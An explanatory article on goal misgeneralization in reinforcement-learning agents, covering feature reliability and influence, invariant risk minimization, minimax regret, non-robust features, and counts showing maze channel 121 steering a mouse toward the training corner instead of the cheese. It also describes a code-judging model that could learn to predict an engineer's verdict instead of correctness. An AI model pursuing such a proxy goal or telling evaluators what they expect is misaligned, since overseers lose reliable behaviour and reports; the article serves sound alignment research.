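# How learned feature activations map to actions under distribution shift

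## Channels, actions and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that plays a game or steers a robot first computes many intermediate quantities, called features, each of which responds to some property of the input. Its last layers then turn those features into an action. Training adjusts the features and the last layers together until the agent does well on the training inputs, but a feature that indicated the right action in training may not do so when the inputs change. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. Inputs are in distribution if they are of the same kinds as in training, and out of distribution otherwise.

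A network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese might have a feature that, in the training mazes, is strongly active almost only when the way to the cheese leads up. The later layers learn to turn a high activation into the move "up", which works in training. If the cheese is then placed somewhere it never was in training, the feature may still become active, in which case the later layers still produce "up" and the mouse walks away from the cheese. The AI Alignment Forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes a real case of this, involving a grid of numbers called channel 121.

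### From image to action probabilities

The game-playing agents in this line of work are convolutional networks, and most learned on Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games in which a program generates every level at random. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite. The network receives one 64 by 64 pixel image, with three colour values per pixel.

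A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across that image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products to get one number. The numbers from all positions form a new grid, called a channel. Because the weights are the same at every position, a channel tends to respond to one local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of yellow, wherever it appears. The network then sets negative numbers to zero, and pooling steps shrink the grids by merging neighbouring values. The next layer does the same with all of these channels together, so its own channels can respond to combinations of patterns, and channels in later layers can respond to objects.

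A channel's activation at a position is the number it holds there. A feature can be a single channel or a direction across several channels, meaning a weighted sum of them. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the platform game CoinRun. The difference hardly mattered at the layer they studied, because the directions that detected coins, enemies and buzzsaws each lay close to a single channel.

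Their network has five convolutional layers with 16 or 32 channels each, followed by two dense layers of 256 and 512 units, in which every unit takes in all the outputs of the layer before. It outputs a score for each of the nine available actions and a tenth number, the value. The maze network is bigger, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations for a single image (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*).

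A feature's readout is everything between that feature and the output. For a channel in the last convolutional layer, the readout is just the dense layers. For a channel halfway through the network, it also includes the remaining convolutions, which makes it harder to follow.

The final scores become probabilities through the softmax function. If z(a) is the score of action a, then

P(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

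Adding 2 to the score of "up" multiplies the odds of "up" against everything else by e², about 7.4. The agent picks its next move at random according to the action probabilities, so the same image can lead to different moves on different runs. For this reason, some studies report the most probable action and others report what happened over a whole game, and these results are not interchangeable. All Procgen games share a list of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in a given game. In the maze, Mini and colleagues count five: up, right, down, left and staying put.

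The maze and CoinRun networks have no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. This makes it easier to trace a move back to a feature. Hilton and colleagues used a version of CoinRun that draws the agent's speed in a corner of the image, because a single frame would not otherwise show it. Networks with memory are harder to trace because their activations also depend on earlier images. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) study one such network, a recurrent one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

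The agent does not use the value to choose its moves. The value comes from the critic, one half of an actor-critic method. The other half, the actor, is the policy, which outputs action probabilities. The critic estimates the total reward still to come, giving later reward less weight. During training, actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more probable. Hilton and colleagues discount by a factor of 0.999 per time step, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 0.90 of a coin collected now. Because the coin is the only reward in CoinRun, the value there amounts to a time-discounted chance of finishing the level.

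In the agents from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the actor and critic share their convolutional layers. One channel can thus feed both outputs through different weights, and it may raise the estimated value a great deal without changing the action. Evidence about what drives the value is therefore only indirect evidence about what drives the agent's actions.

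### Reliability and influence

It is easy to run together how good a sign a feature is and how much the network depends on it. The first of these is reliability, how often the action a feature indicates is the correct one when the feature is active:

reliability of f for action a = P(correct action is a | f is active).

The correct action is the one that serves the intended goal, such as reaching the cheese, regardless of what the network does. The formula requires two choices. Activations vary by degree, so we have to choose a threshold above which the feature counts as active. We also have to choose which inputs to compute the probability over, because the same feature has one reliability on training mazes and another on test mazes.

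Influence is how much the action changes when the activation changes and everything else about the input stays as it was. One way to write it is

influence of f on action a = P(agent takes a | f as it is) − P(agent takes a | f set to zero).

Zero is a convenient comparison, but researchers can also increase an activation. Mini and colleagues set just one of those 32,768 activations to a large positive value, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze.

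How often an action is correct when a feature is active can change independently of how much the feature affects the probability of that action. In a hypothetical example, "up" is correct in 98 of the 100 training mazes in which a feature is active, and setting the feature to zero lowers the probability of "up" from 0.9 to 0.3.

- Same network, cheese moved: "up" is now correct in 35 of 100 mazes, and zeroing the feature still lowers "up" from 0.9 to 0.3.
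- Same training mazes, readout weight on the feature cut to about a seventh: "up" is still correct in 98 of 100, and zeroing the feature lowers "up" only from 0.4 to 0.3.

In the first line, reliability has collapsed while influence is unchanged; the second line shows the reverse. The first case is the dangerous one, and it is also more likely in practice, because a network's weights usually stay fixed after training while the world changes. In the extreme form of the second case, the readout completely ignores a feature that is an excellent sign of the right action. A researcher can use such a feature to learn what information the network contains, but not to explain why the agent moved.

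Even with fixed weights, a feature's influence on the action can change, because it depends on what the other features contribute. If several features already contribute strongly to "up", the probability of "up" is close to 1 and removing any one of them changes it little. Such redundancy is common. Mini and colleagues, for example, found eleven channels in the maze network whose activations follow the position of the cheese. A shift that changes the other features can therefore change this feature's influence, so influence measured in training mazes has to be measured again in the new ones.

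Researchers can measure a feature's reliability by counting, which only requires recording when the feature is active and what the correct action was. To measure its influence, they have to change the activation and run the rest of the network again. Counts alone cannot establish influence, because an active feature and a move may occur together only because they share a cause elsewhere in the network.

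A reliability figure also needs a base rate for comparison. If the cheese is always towards the top right and the mouse starts at the bottom left, "up" will be correct fairly often whether or not any feature is active.

### The maze and CoinRun

Both test cases come from Langosco and colleagues, who altered two Procgen games so that the goal is placed differently in training and testing. The problem this creates is separate from ordinary overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents need to train on as many as 10,000 different levels before they play new levels about as well as familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000, so new walls and obstacles alone should not have hurt their agents' performance much.

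In the maze, the mouse starts at the bottom left of a grid of up to 25 by 25 squares. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues first present an agent trained with the cheese always exactly in the top-right corner. They also trained a series of 15 networks with the cheese placed at random in a top-right region, which grew from 1 by 1 squares for the first network to 15 by 15 for the last. Mini and colleagues used the fifth network for most of their work, as did the post on channel 121. That network was trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 region, but in testing the cheese can be anywhere.

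The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Every square therefore has a single correct next step towards the cheese, which makes reliability easy to measure. Many mazes are useless for telling goals apart because the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner. The informative ones contain a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge.

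Mini and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so it does not always head for the corner. A regression on three distances (from the cheese to the corner, and from the decision square to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path) predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That is a real but modest improvement, and distance leaves much of the agent's choice in a given maze unexplained.

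CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, Langosco and colleagues placed it at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

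CoinRun differs from the maze in two ways that affect what researchers can measure. First, the maze agent sees the entire maze at once, whereas the CoinRun agent sees only a window that moves with it. Hilton and colleagues observe that in their version coins never appear in the left half of the picture, so a coin behind the agent would itself be a new kind of input. Second, researchers can't always identify a single correct move in CoinRun, as they can in a maze without loops, because several sequences of runs and jumps may reach the same coin and a fraction of a second can decide whether a jump is right. Hilton and colleagues also trained on the original CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version that Langosco and colleagues modified, so features found in one network may not exist in the other.

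### Failing to act well and acting well towards the wrong end

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In a failure of capability, the agent loses its skill. In goal misgeneralization, it earns little reward in the new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a reward other than the intended one. In their CoinRun experiments, they counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end.

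"Appearing to optimise" needs a strict definition, since almost any behaviour optimises some goal if the goal can be chosen afterwards. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two families of explanation for an agent's path. In one, the path comes from an agent seeking a goal from a fixed list, and in the other it comes from a device, a rule that maps observations to moves without any goal. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if reward is low and the goal-seeking family gives the observed paths a higher probability on average.

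The researchers tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths that led to the true goal. Paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The definition therefore separates the two failures here, but the researchers constructed these paths by hand to be clear cases, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They judged the maze and CoinRun agents by watching their behaviour.

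Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widen the definition to any learning system and add a condition: the model must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring the capability out. Their main example shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and scored worse than if it had done nothing, although it could see the repeated penalties.

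Both definitions concern behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require the model to represent a goal internally. We therefore cannot tell from either definition which features produced the behaviour, nor can we tell from a fall in reliability. The "up" feature would become less reliable in the new mazes if it became active at random, but also if it consistently pointed the way to the old corner. The mouse would dither in the first case and go to that corner in the second. Distinguishing the two requires checking the feature against the corner as well as the cheese.

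## Why a feature can predict the right action in training and not elsewhere

A feature can become less reliable even though it responds to the scene exactly as it did before. We can see how by using Bayes' rule to split reliability into its parts.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Take the action "up" and let b be the base rate, the share of cases in which "up" is correct. Let h be the hit rate, the share of those cases in which the feature is active, and q the false-alarm rate, the share of all other cases in which it is active. The feature is then active and right in a share h·b of all cases, and active and wrong in a share q·(1 − b), so

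reliability = h·b / (h·b + q·(1 − b)).

Suppose a detector fires on 90% of the "up" cases and on 10% of the others. If half of 1,000 cases are "up", it fires on 450 of them and on 50 of the other 500, so its reliability, the share of its firings that are correct, is 450 out of 500, or 90%. If only a tenth are "up", it fires on 90 of the 100 "up" cases and on 90 of the other 900, so its reliability is 50%. Reliability falls even though the detector is the same, because there are fewer "up" cases to detect and more other cases that can set off a false alarm.

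Writing the rule in terms of odds separates the detector from the mix of cases:

odds that "up" is correct when the feature is active = (h / q) × b / (1 − b).

Here h/q is 9 regardless of the share of "up" cases. An active feature raises the odds of "up" from 1:1 to 9:1 when half the cases are "up", and from 1:9 to 1:1 when a tenth are. The feature is still good evidence in the second case, and a readout fitted to the balanced cases needs only a small correction. In a choice between "up" and everything else, subtracting ln 9 (about 2.2) from the "up" score on every input corrects the probabilities.

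Now take a feature that fires exactly when the way to the top-right corner leads up. As a corner detector it is perfect. Its reliability for reaching the cheese is

P(the way to the cheese leads up | the way to the corner leads up),

which is the rate at which cheese and corner agree in the cases where the feature is active. With the cheese always in the corner, that is 100%. If we move the cheese so that the two agree in 35 of 100 such cases, it is 35%. The corner is a proxy for the cheese, a property that goes with the intended goal in training and can come apart from it elsewhere.

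This failure is worse than a change of base rate. If "up" is correct in 35% of all the new cases, the same rate as when the feature is active, then the feature's being active doesn't change the odds that "up" is correct, and adding a constant to the score can't fix that. The 35% also depends on where the mouse is. At the decision square, a pure corner feature is wrong every time it is active.

### Three ways for the link to break

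A feature leads to the right action only if three conditions hold, and each can fail separately: the feature detects something in the scene, what it detects implies that action, and the readout turns the activation into that action.

- The feature no longer detects its object. If the cheese appears in a new colour, a cheese feature may stay inactive, or it may respond to some other yellow thing.
- The feature still detects its object, but the object no longer implies the action. This is what happens to the corner feature when the cheese moves.
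- The readout weighs the feature differently. Further training can change its weights, and even with fixed weights, unfamiliar inputs can change the feature's influence.

If the feature carries no information about the right action beyond the presence of its object, then

reliability = P(correct | object) · P(object | active) + P(correct | no object) · P(no object | active).

Suppose that in training the object is present 95% of the time when the feature is active, and the action is correct in 95% of cases with the object and 25% of cases without it. Reliability is then about 92%. If detection worsens so that the object is present only half the time, reliability drops to 60%. If detection stays the same but the action is correct in only 40% of cases with the object, reliability drops to 39%. The formula does not include changes in the readout.

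We cannot identify what failed from a lower reliability figure alone. To check whether the feature still detects the object as well as before, we need its hit and false-alarm rates, because P(object | active) also falls when the object becomes rarer. We can count how often the object and the correct action go together in the scenes without running the network. To check the readout, we have to measure the feature's influence on the network's actions.

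*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components of the environment that can change: the initial state, how observations arise from states, how the policy's choices are carried out, how actions change the state, and the reward. Moving the cheese changes the initial state, while recolouring it on the screen changes the observation. In the published benchmarks and small grid experiments the paper covers, no method did best under every kind of change, so success under one shift is weak evidence of success under another. A single change in the environment can also cause several failures inside the policy. For example, cheese in an unfamiliar part of the maze could make a cheese feature unreliable and a corner feature misleading at the same time.

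*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The maze shift changes only the inputs. The image shows the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so the correct move for a given image is the same in training and testing. But the corner feature does not encode the position of the cheese, so its relation to the correct move changes even though the task stays the same.

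### Requiring the same relation in every environment

One response is to look for features whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the training data come from several known environments, such as different countries. In their example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. This difference suggests that pasture is not part of what makes something a cow. Pooling the pictures would hide the difference.

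Write Φ(X) for the features computed from input X, and Y for the correct answer. The invariance condition is

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is equal in all environments,

for every feature value h that the environments share. If Y is 1 when "up" is correct and 0 otherwise, this expectation is a probability. For one on-off feature, the condition then amounts to equal reliability in every environment, together with an equal chance that "up" is correct when the feature is inactive. The detector with 90% reliability in one set of cases and 50% in another violates it, so the condition demands more than a working detector. A feature that never varies can satisfy it and predict nothing, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues also ask for low error.

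Their simplest example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus more noise. X₁ and the first noise term both have variance σ², which differs between environments, and the second noise term has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in every environment. The best linear prediction from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the pooled data, so the resulting model relies almost entirely on X₂. If a new environment sets X₂ to a million, the prediction will be far too high.

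Finding features for which a single classifier is best in every environment is hard, because every candidate set of features needs a separate search for its best classifiers. The practical version of the method replaces this search with a penalty. It minimises

Σ over environments e of { R_e(Φ) + λ · |∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1|² },

where Φ now stands for the network's whole output score, R_e is the average error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the scores are not the best ones for that environment.

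Suppose a network predicts a label from colour alone, and colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. Trained on equal amounts of data from both, the network learns to give the label that matches the colour a probability of 85%, which is a score of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The best score would be 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. Shrinking the scores by a fifth would therefore reduce the error in the first environment, and increasing them by about a quarter would reduce it in the second, so relying on colour incurs a penalty in both.

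Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, coloured red or green so that colour matched the label at these two rates. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time, so colour was the better cue in training. In the test environment, colour matched the label 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy there, and the penalised version reached 66.9%, close to the 73.0% of a network given the digits in grey.

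The weakness of relying on invariance is the number of training environments its guarantee requires. For the linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across at least d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments extends to all environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent directions the features keep. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 dimensions, so r = 10 gives about 13,500 environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

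Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a sharper result for a model with two groups of hidden features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while environmental features, which have d_e dimensions, do not. Suppose the input is a linear mixture of the two and data are unlimited. Then, apart from degenerate cases, the ideal predictor, which uses only invariant features, is the optimum of the original constrained objective of invariant risk minimization if and only if there are more than d_e training environments. For example, ten environmental dimensions require at least eleven training environments.

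If there are at least as many environmental features as training environments, some weighted sum of those features generally has the same relation to the label in every training environment, because each environment adds only one equation for the weights to satisfy. This sum passes the invariance test and also lowers the training error, because it adds information about the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even a predictor built only from environmental features can pass the test, and can make fewer mistakes than the ideal predictor in environments where those features are informative enough. The coloured digits have fewer misleading features (one) than training environments (two), so the method's success there is consistent with this condition, although the theorem does not cover nonlinear networks.

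Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor for the nonlinear case that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and has almost no penalty under the version of the penalty used in practice. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong on roughly 97.5% of inputs or more. This proves that a bad solution can have almost no penalty, but not that training will find that solution.

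All of these methods need training environments that differ in how the proxy relates to the goal. If the cheese is in the corner in every environment, the corner feature is 100% reliable in each and so satisfies the invariance condition.

### When two goals agree on the training data

A network might have a cheese feature c, which is 1 when the path to the cheese leads up and 0 otherwise, and a corner feature k defined the same way for the corner. The readout adds w₁·c + w₂·k to the score of "up". If c and k are equal in every training maze, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the output, so weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 all produce the same scores and the same training error. In a new maze where only the path to the corner leads up, these weights add 0, 2 and 4 to the score. Training on more mazes where c and k are equal would not reveal this difference, because all three readouts would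 still have the same error.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that also covers cases where the proxy goal and the true goal agree imperfectly in training. A level, such as one maze, is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the highest possible total discounted reward under the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the probability of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

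Their first theorem assumes returns between 0 and 1 and a training method that finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but has a true return there more than βC below the best possible. For example, suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of training (α = 0.01) and 90% of deployment (β = 0.9), with ε = 0.02 and C = 0.5. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but can lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

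Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training to minimise worst-case regret avoids this. Regret is the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best possible return there. If training minimises average regret on the worst mix of levels an adversary could choose, any policy within ε of that optimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment. This works because the adversary would choose levels where pursuing the proxy fails. The guarantee requires that training can generate those levels and reward the right behaviour in them. In their experiments, practical versions of the method did not always reach the optimum.

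Training examples may not separate the intended goal from another goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Their lemma applies to a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal on new distributions.

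One example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions and depends mainly on the premise that the training method may output any agent that does equally well. Real training methods tend towards some solutions more than others, and the lemma does not model this tendency, called inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their first theorem is about what is possible and does not model inductive bias either. Neither result therefore gives the probability that a real network will learn the proxy.

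### Why training may favour the proxy

Explanations for why a learner would pick the proxy are mostly hypotheses. Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary, but not sufficient, for goal misgeneralization: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that stops matching the goal in the new environment. They also expect proxies to be easier to learn, because the relevant features may be simpler or because the proxy may provide feedback more often. In CoinRun, an agent can learn to move right without detecting the coin, and its progress to the right is visible long before it collects the coin. Their experiments show that agents learn proxies, but not which of these properties is responsible.

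The readout with a cheese feature and a corner feature shows how such a bias could arise. Suppose the corner feature's activation is 2, the cheese feature's is 1, and gradient descent trains both weights from zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so the corner weight grows twice as fast. Because the corner activation is also twice as large, the corner contributes four times as much to the score as the cheese. If together they add 4 to the score of "up", the corner adds 3.2 and the cheese 0.8. This calculation applies to a linear readout of fixed features. It doesn't establish the same result for a deep network, whose features change as it learns.

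Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which an outcome is a million times its cause, and an effect is about a million times the outcome. A model needs a weight of a million to predict the outcome from its cause, but only about a millionth to predict it from the effect. They argue that training methods which favour small weights will therefore use the effect. They also suggest that misleading cues are often simpler to detect than the relevant ones, as a large patch of green is simpler than the shape of a cow.

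A proxy learned early can also slow down learning of the intended feature. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient that raises the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that answer. When a corner feature raises p from 0.5 to 0.98, the value of 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.02, so the gradient for learning from the cheese is a twenty-fifth of what it was. This calculation covers a single example under this loss, and experiments would have to show whether the effect explains what the game-playing agents learned.

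### Features that predict well but break easily

A feature can be useful across a whole dataset and still be fragile. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used this idea to explain adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They consider labels y of +1 or −1 and features f with mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if

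E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if

E[min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. In this framework, standard training distinguishes features only by usefulness, so it does not select against non-robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn anything from fragile features alone. They altered each training image very slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class. Almost every label looked wrong to a person. They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the new classes at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training.

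In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier that relied on them would have done worse than guessing on ordinary images, but the networks reached 43.7% accuracy, so they must have learned something else that also predicts the class of ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues' theorems cover only a simple problem with two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes. Their claim about natural images rests on experiments, and they accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

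Later work disputes what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether they are real properties of the world or artefacts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with training methods that do not use labels. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what the network had learned, as a fraction of the performance from natural images. For CIFAR-10 and a method that learns to match altered copies of the same image, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.433. In the worst case across all the methods tested, non-robust features scored 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts specific to one way of training. A feature's usefulness can therefore depend on how the network learns, even when the data do not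 change.

The mechanism is also unsettled. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that a major cause may be superposition, in which a network packs more features into its activations than there are dimensions to keep them apart. They found that adversarial training, which includes such altered images, reduces superposition in toy models and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the account by Ilyas and colleagues, with the explanation that adversarial training discards non-robust features and so leaves fewer to pack in. In a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, adversarial training discarded exactly those features. This supports the explanation under controlled conditions, but it can't be checked the same way on natural images,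 where the fragile features aren't known in advance.

Fragility in this sense differs from failing when the cheese moves. A corner feature can withstand any small change to the pixels and still be useless once the cheese is elsewhere. A fragile texture feature may predict the label in every ordinary set of photographs and fail only when someone tampers with the image.

Game-playing agents seem to depend on fragile features too. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a small change to the image in one state of an Atari game, applied the same change in other states, and looked for a large loss of reward that random changes of the same size did not cause. The directions of the harmful changes were strongly correlated across states and, in several cases, across games. She takes this as support for the hypothesis that the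 games share non-robust features. Because the games provide no label for the correct action in each state, she judged the changes by total reward. Her results show that the agents are sensitive to these directions, but not how often the directions indicated the right action in unchanged images.

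## Counting how often an active channel points the right way

In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Jan Betley measured a feature's reliability by counting how often one channel indicated the way to the cheese, both in mazes like the training ones and in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

### Finding channel 121

Betley began with two mazes that differ by a single wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in one maze and right in the other. An activation unrelated to this choice should be about the same in both mazes, so a large difference marks a candidate. Some activations vary a lot from maze to maze anyway, so the search compares each difference with the activation's usual spread, such as its standard deviation across random mazes. A difference of 5 stands out if the activation usually varies by 0.5, but not if it usually varies by 10.

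Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, just before the dense layers, showed the strongest effect. Betley summed the activations across the channel's grid into one number. None of the activations is negative, so they cannot cancel out. The sum discards the location of the activity, but the only spatial pattern Betley found was high values around the mouse.

Rotating the two mazes by quarter turns gives eight mazes, and the path to the cheese leads up in two of them. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in those two mazes and ranged from 1.4 to 10.4 in the other six.

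Eight versions of one pair are little evidence about the channel, so Betley next generated 1,000 random mazes with the cheese in the training region (the top-right 5 by 5 squares) and 1,000 with the cheese outside it. All were 25 by 25 squares, with the mouse on a random square from which it could move up. When the cheese was in the training region and the sum was above 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, high sums still tended to go with "up", but there were many more exceptions. The rest of the study uses a threshold of 30 based on this comparison.

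### The counts at the decision square

For the main counts, Betley kept only mazes in which the channel's sum was above 30 and the mouse stood on the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. From that square, "up" can lead to the cheese or the corner, but not both. He recorded where "up" led and whether it was the network's most probable move.

With the cheese in the training region, the 1,000 mazes divided as follows:

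| | "Up" leads to the cheese | "Up" leads to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes up | 995 | 2 |
| Mouse goes another way | 0 | 3 |

With the cheese outside the training region, another 1,000 mazes gave these counts:

| | "Up" leads to the cheese | "Up" leads to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes up | 347 | 604 |
| Mouse goes another way | 44 | 5 |

When the channel was high, "up" led to the cheese in 99.5% of the training-like mazes but only 39.1% of the shifted ones. The mouse still went up in 95.1% of the shifted mazes, compared with 99.7% of the training-like ones.

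At a decision square, channel 121's reliability lies between the 100% that a pure cheese detector would have and the 0% of a pure corner detector. In the shifted mazes, a high sum still marked the start of a route to the cheese or the corner, but it was more often the route to the corner. The channel did not become active at random, because "up" would then sometimes have led to neither place, and that never happened in the 2,000 mazes.

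The 39.1% figure applies only to decision squares. On many other squares, the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction, so a corner detector is right by coincidence. The channel is therefore probably more reliable across all squares of the shifted mazes.

In 49 of the shifted mazes, the mouse did not go up although the channel was high. In 44 of them, "up" led to the cheese, so the rest of the network was not correcting a misleading channel, and the mouse would have done better to go up. The mouse went another way in 11.3% of the mazes where "up" led to the cheese, but in only 0.8% of those where it led to the corner. Other features in the network thus seem to have steered the mouse toward the corner too.

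Channel 73, which goes with "right", behaved in almost the same way as channel 121. When its sum was above 30 and the mouse was on the decision square, "right" led to the cheese in 98% of training-like mazes and 33% of shifted ones. The mouse went right in 98% of mazes in both groups. Betley checked three times that the close match between the channels did not come from computing the same thing twice. Up and right are mirror images in this environment, and the second channel shows that the pattern holds for both directions. It is weaker evidence about other networks, since both channels come from the same training run.

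### What precision, recall, AUROC and calibration miss

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If we treat a sum above 30 as the prediction "the way to the cheese leads up", precision is what the previous sections called reliability, which was 99.5% in training-like mazes and 39.1% in shifted ones. Precision depends on the base rate and leaves out every maze where the channel stayed below the threshold. The 391 shifted mazes where this prediction was made and was correct could therefore be nearly all the shifted mazes where the way to the cheese leads up, or a small fraction of them.

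Recall fills that gap. It is the share of all positive cases that the prediction catches, which is the hit rate h from Bayes' rule:

recall = P(channel above 30 | the way to the cheese leads up).

We can't compute the channel's recall from the two tables, because they contain only mazes where the channel is above 30. But within these mazes, we can treat the mouse's own move as a prediction of the cheese's direction. In the shifted mazes, the cheese was upwards 391 times and the mouse went up in 347 of those, a recall of 88.7%. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a mouse that always went up would have a recall of 100%. Here there were 604 false alarms, where the mouse went up but the cheese was not upwards.

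AUROC takes false alarms into account and needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. For a prediction that is only yes or no, it reduces to

AUROC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2.

In the shifted mazes, the mouse's move has a hit rate of 88.7% and a false-alarm rate of 99.2% (604 out of 609), so its AUROC is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. In the training-like mazes, the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 2 out of 5, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. That seems low for a mouse that made at most two mistakes in 1,000 mazes because half of the AUROC depends on the negative cases, and there were only five of them.

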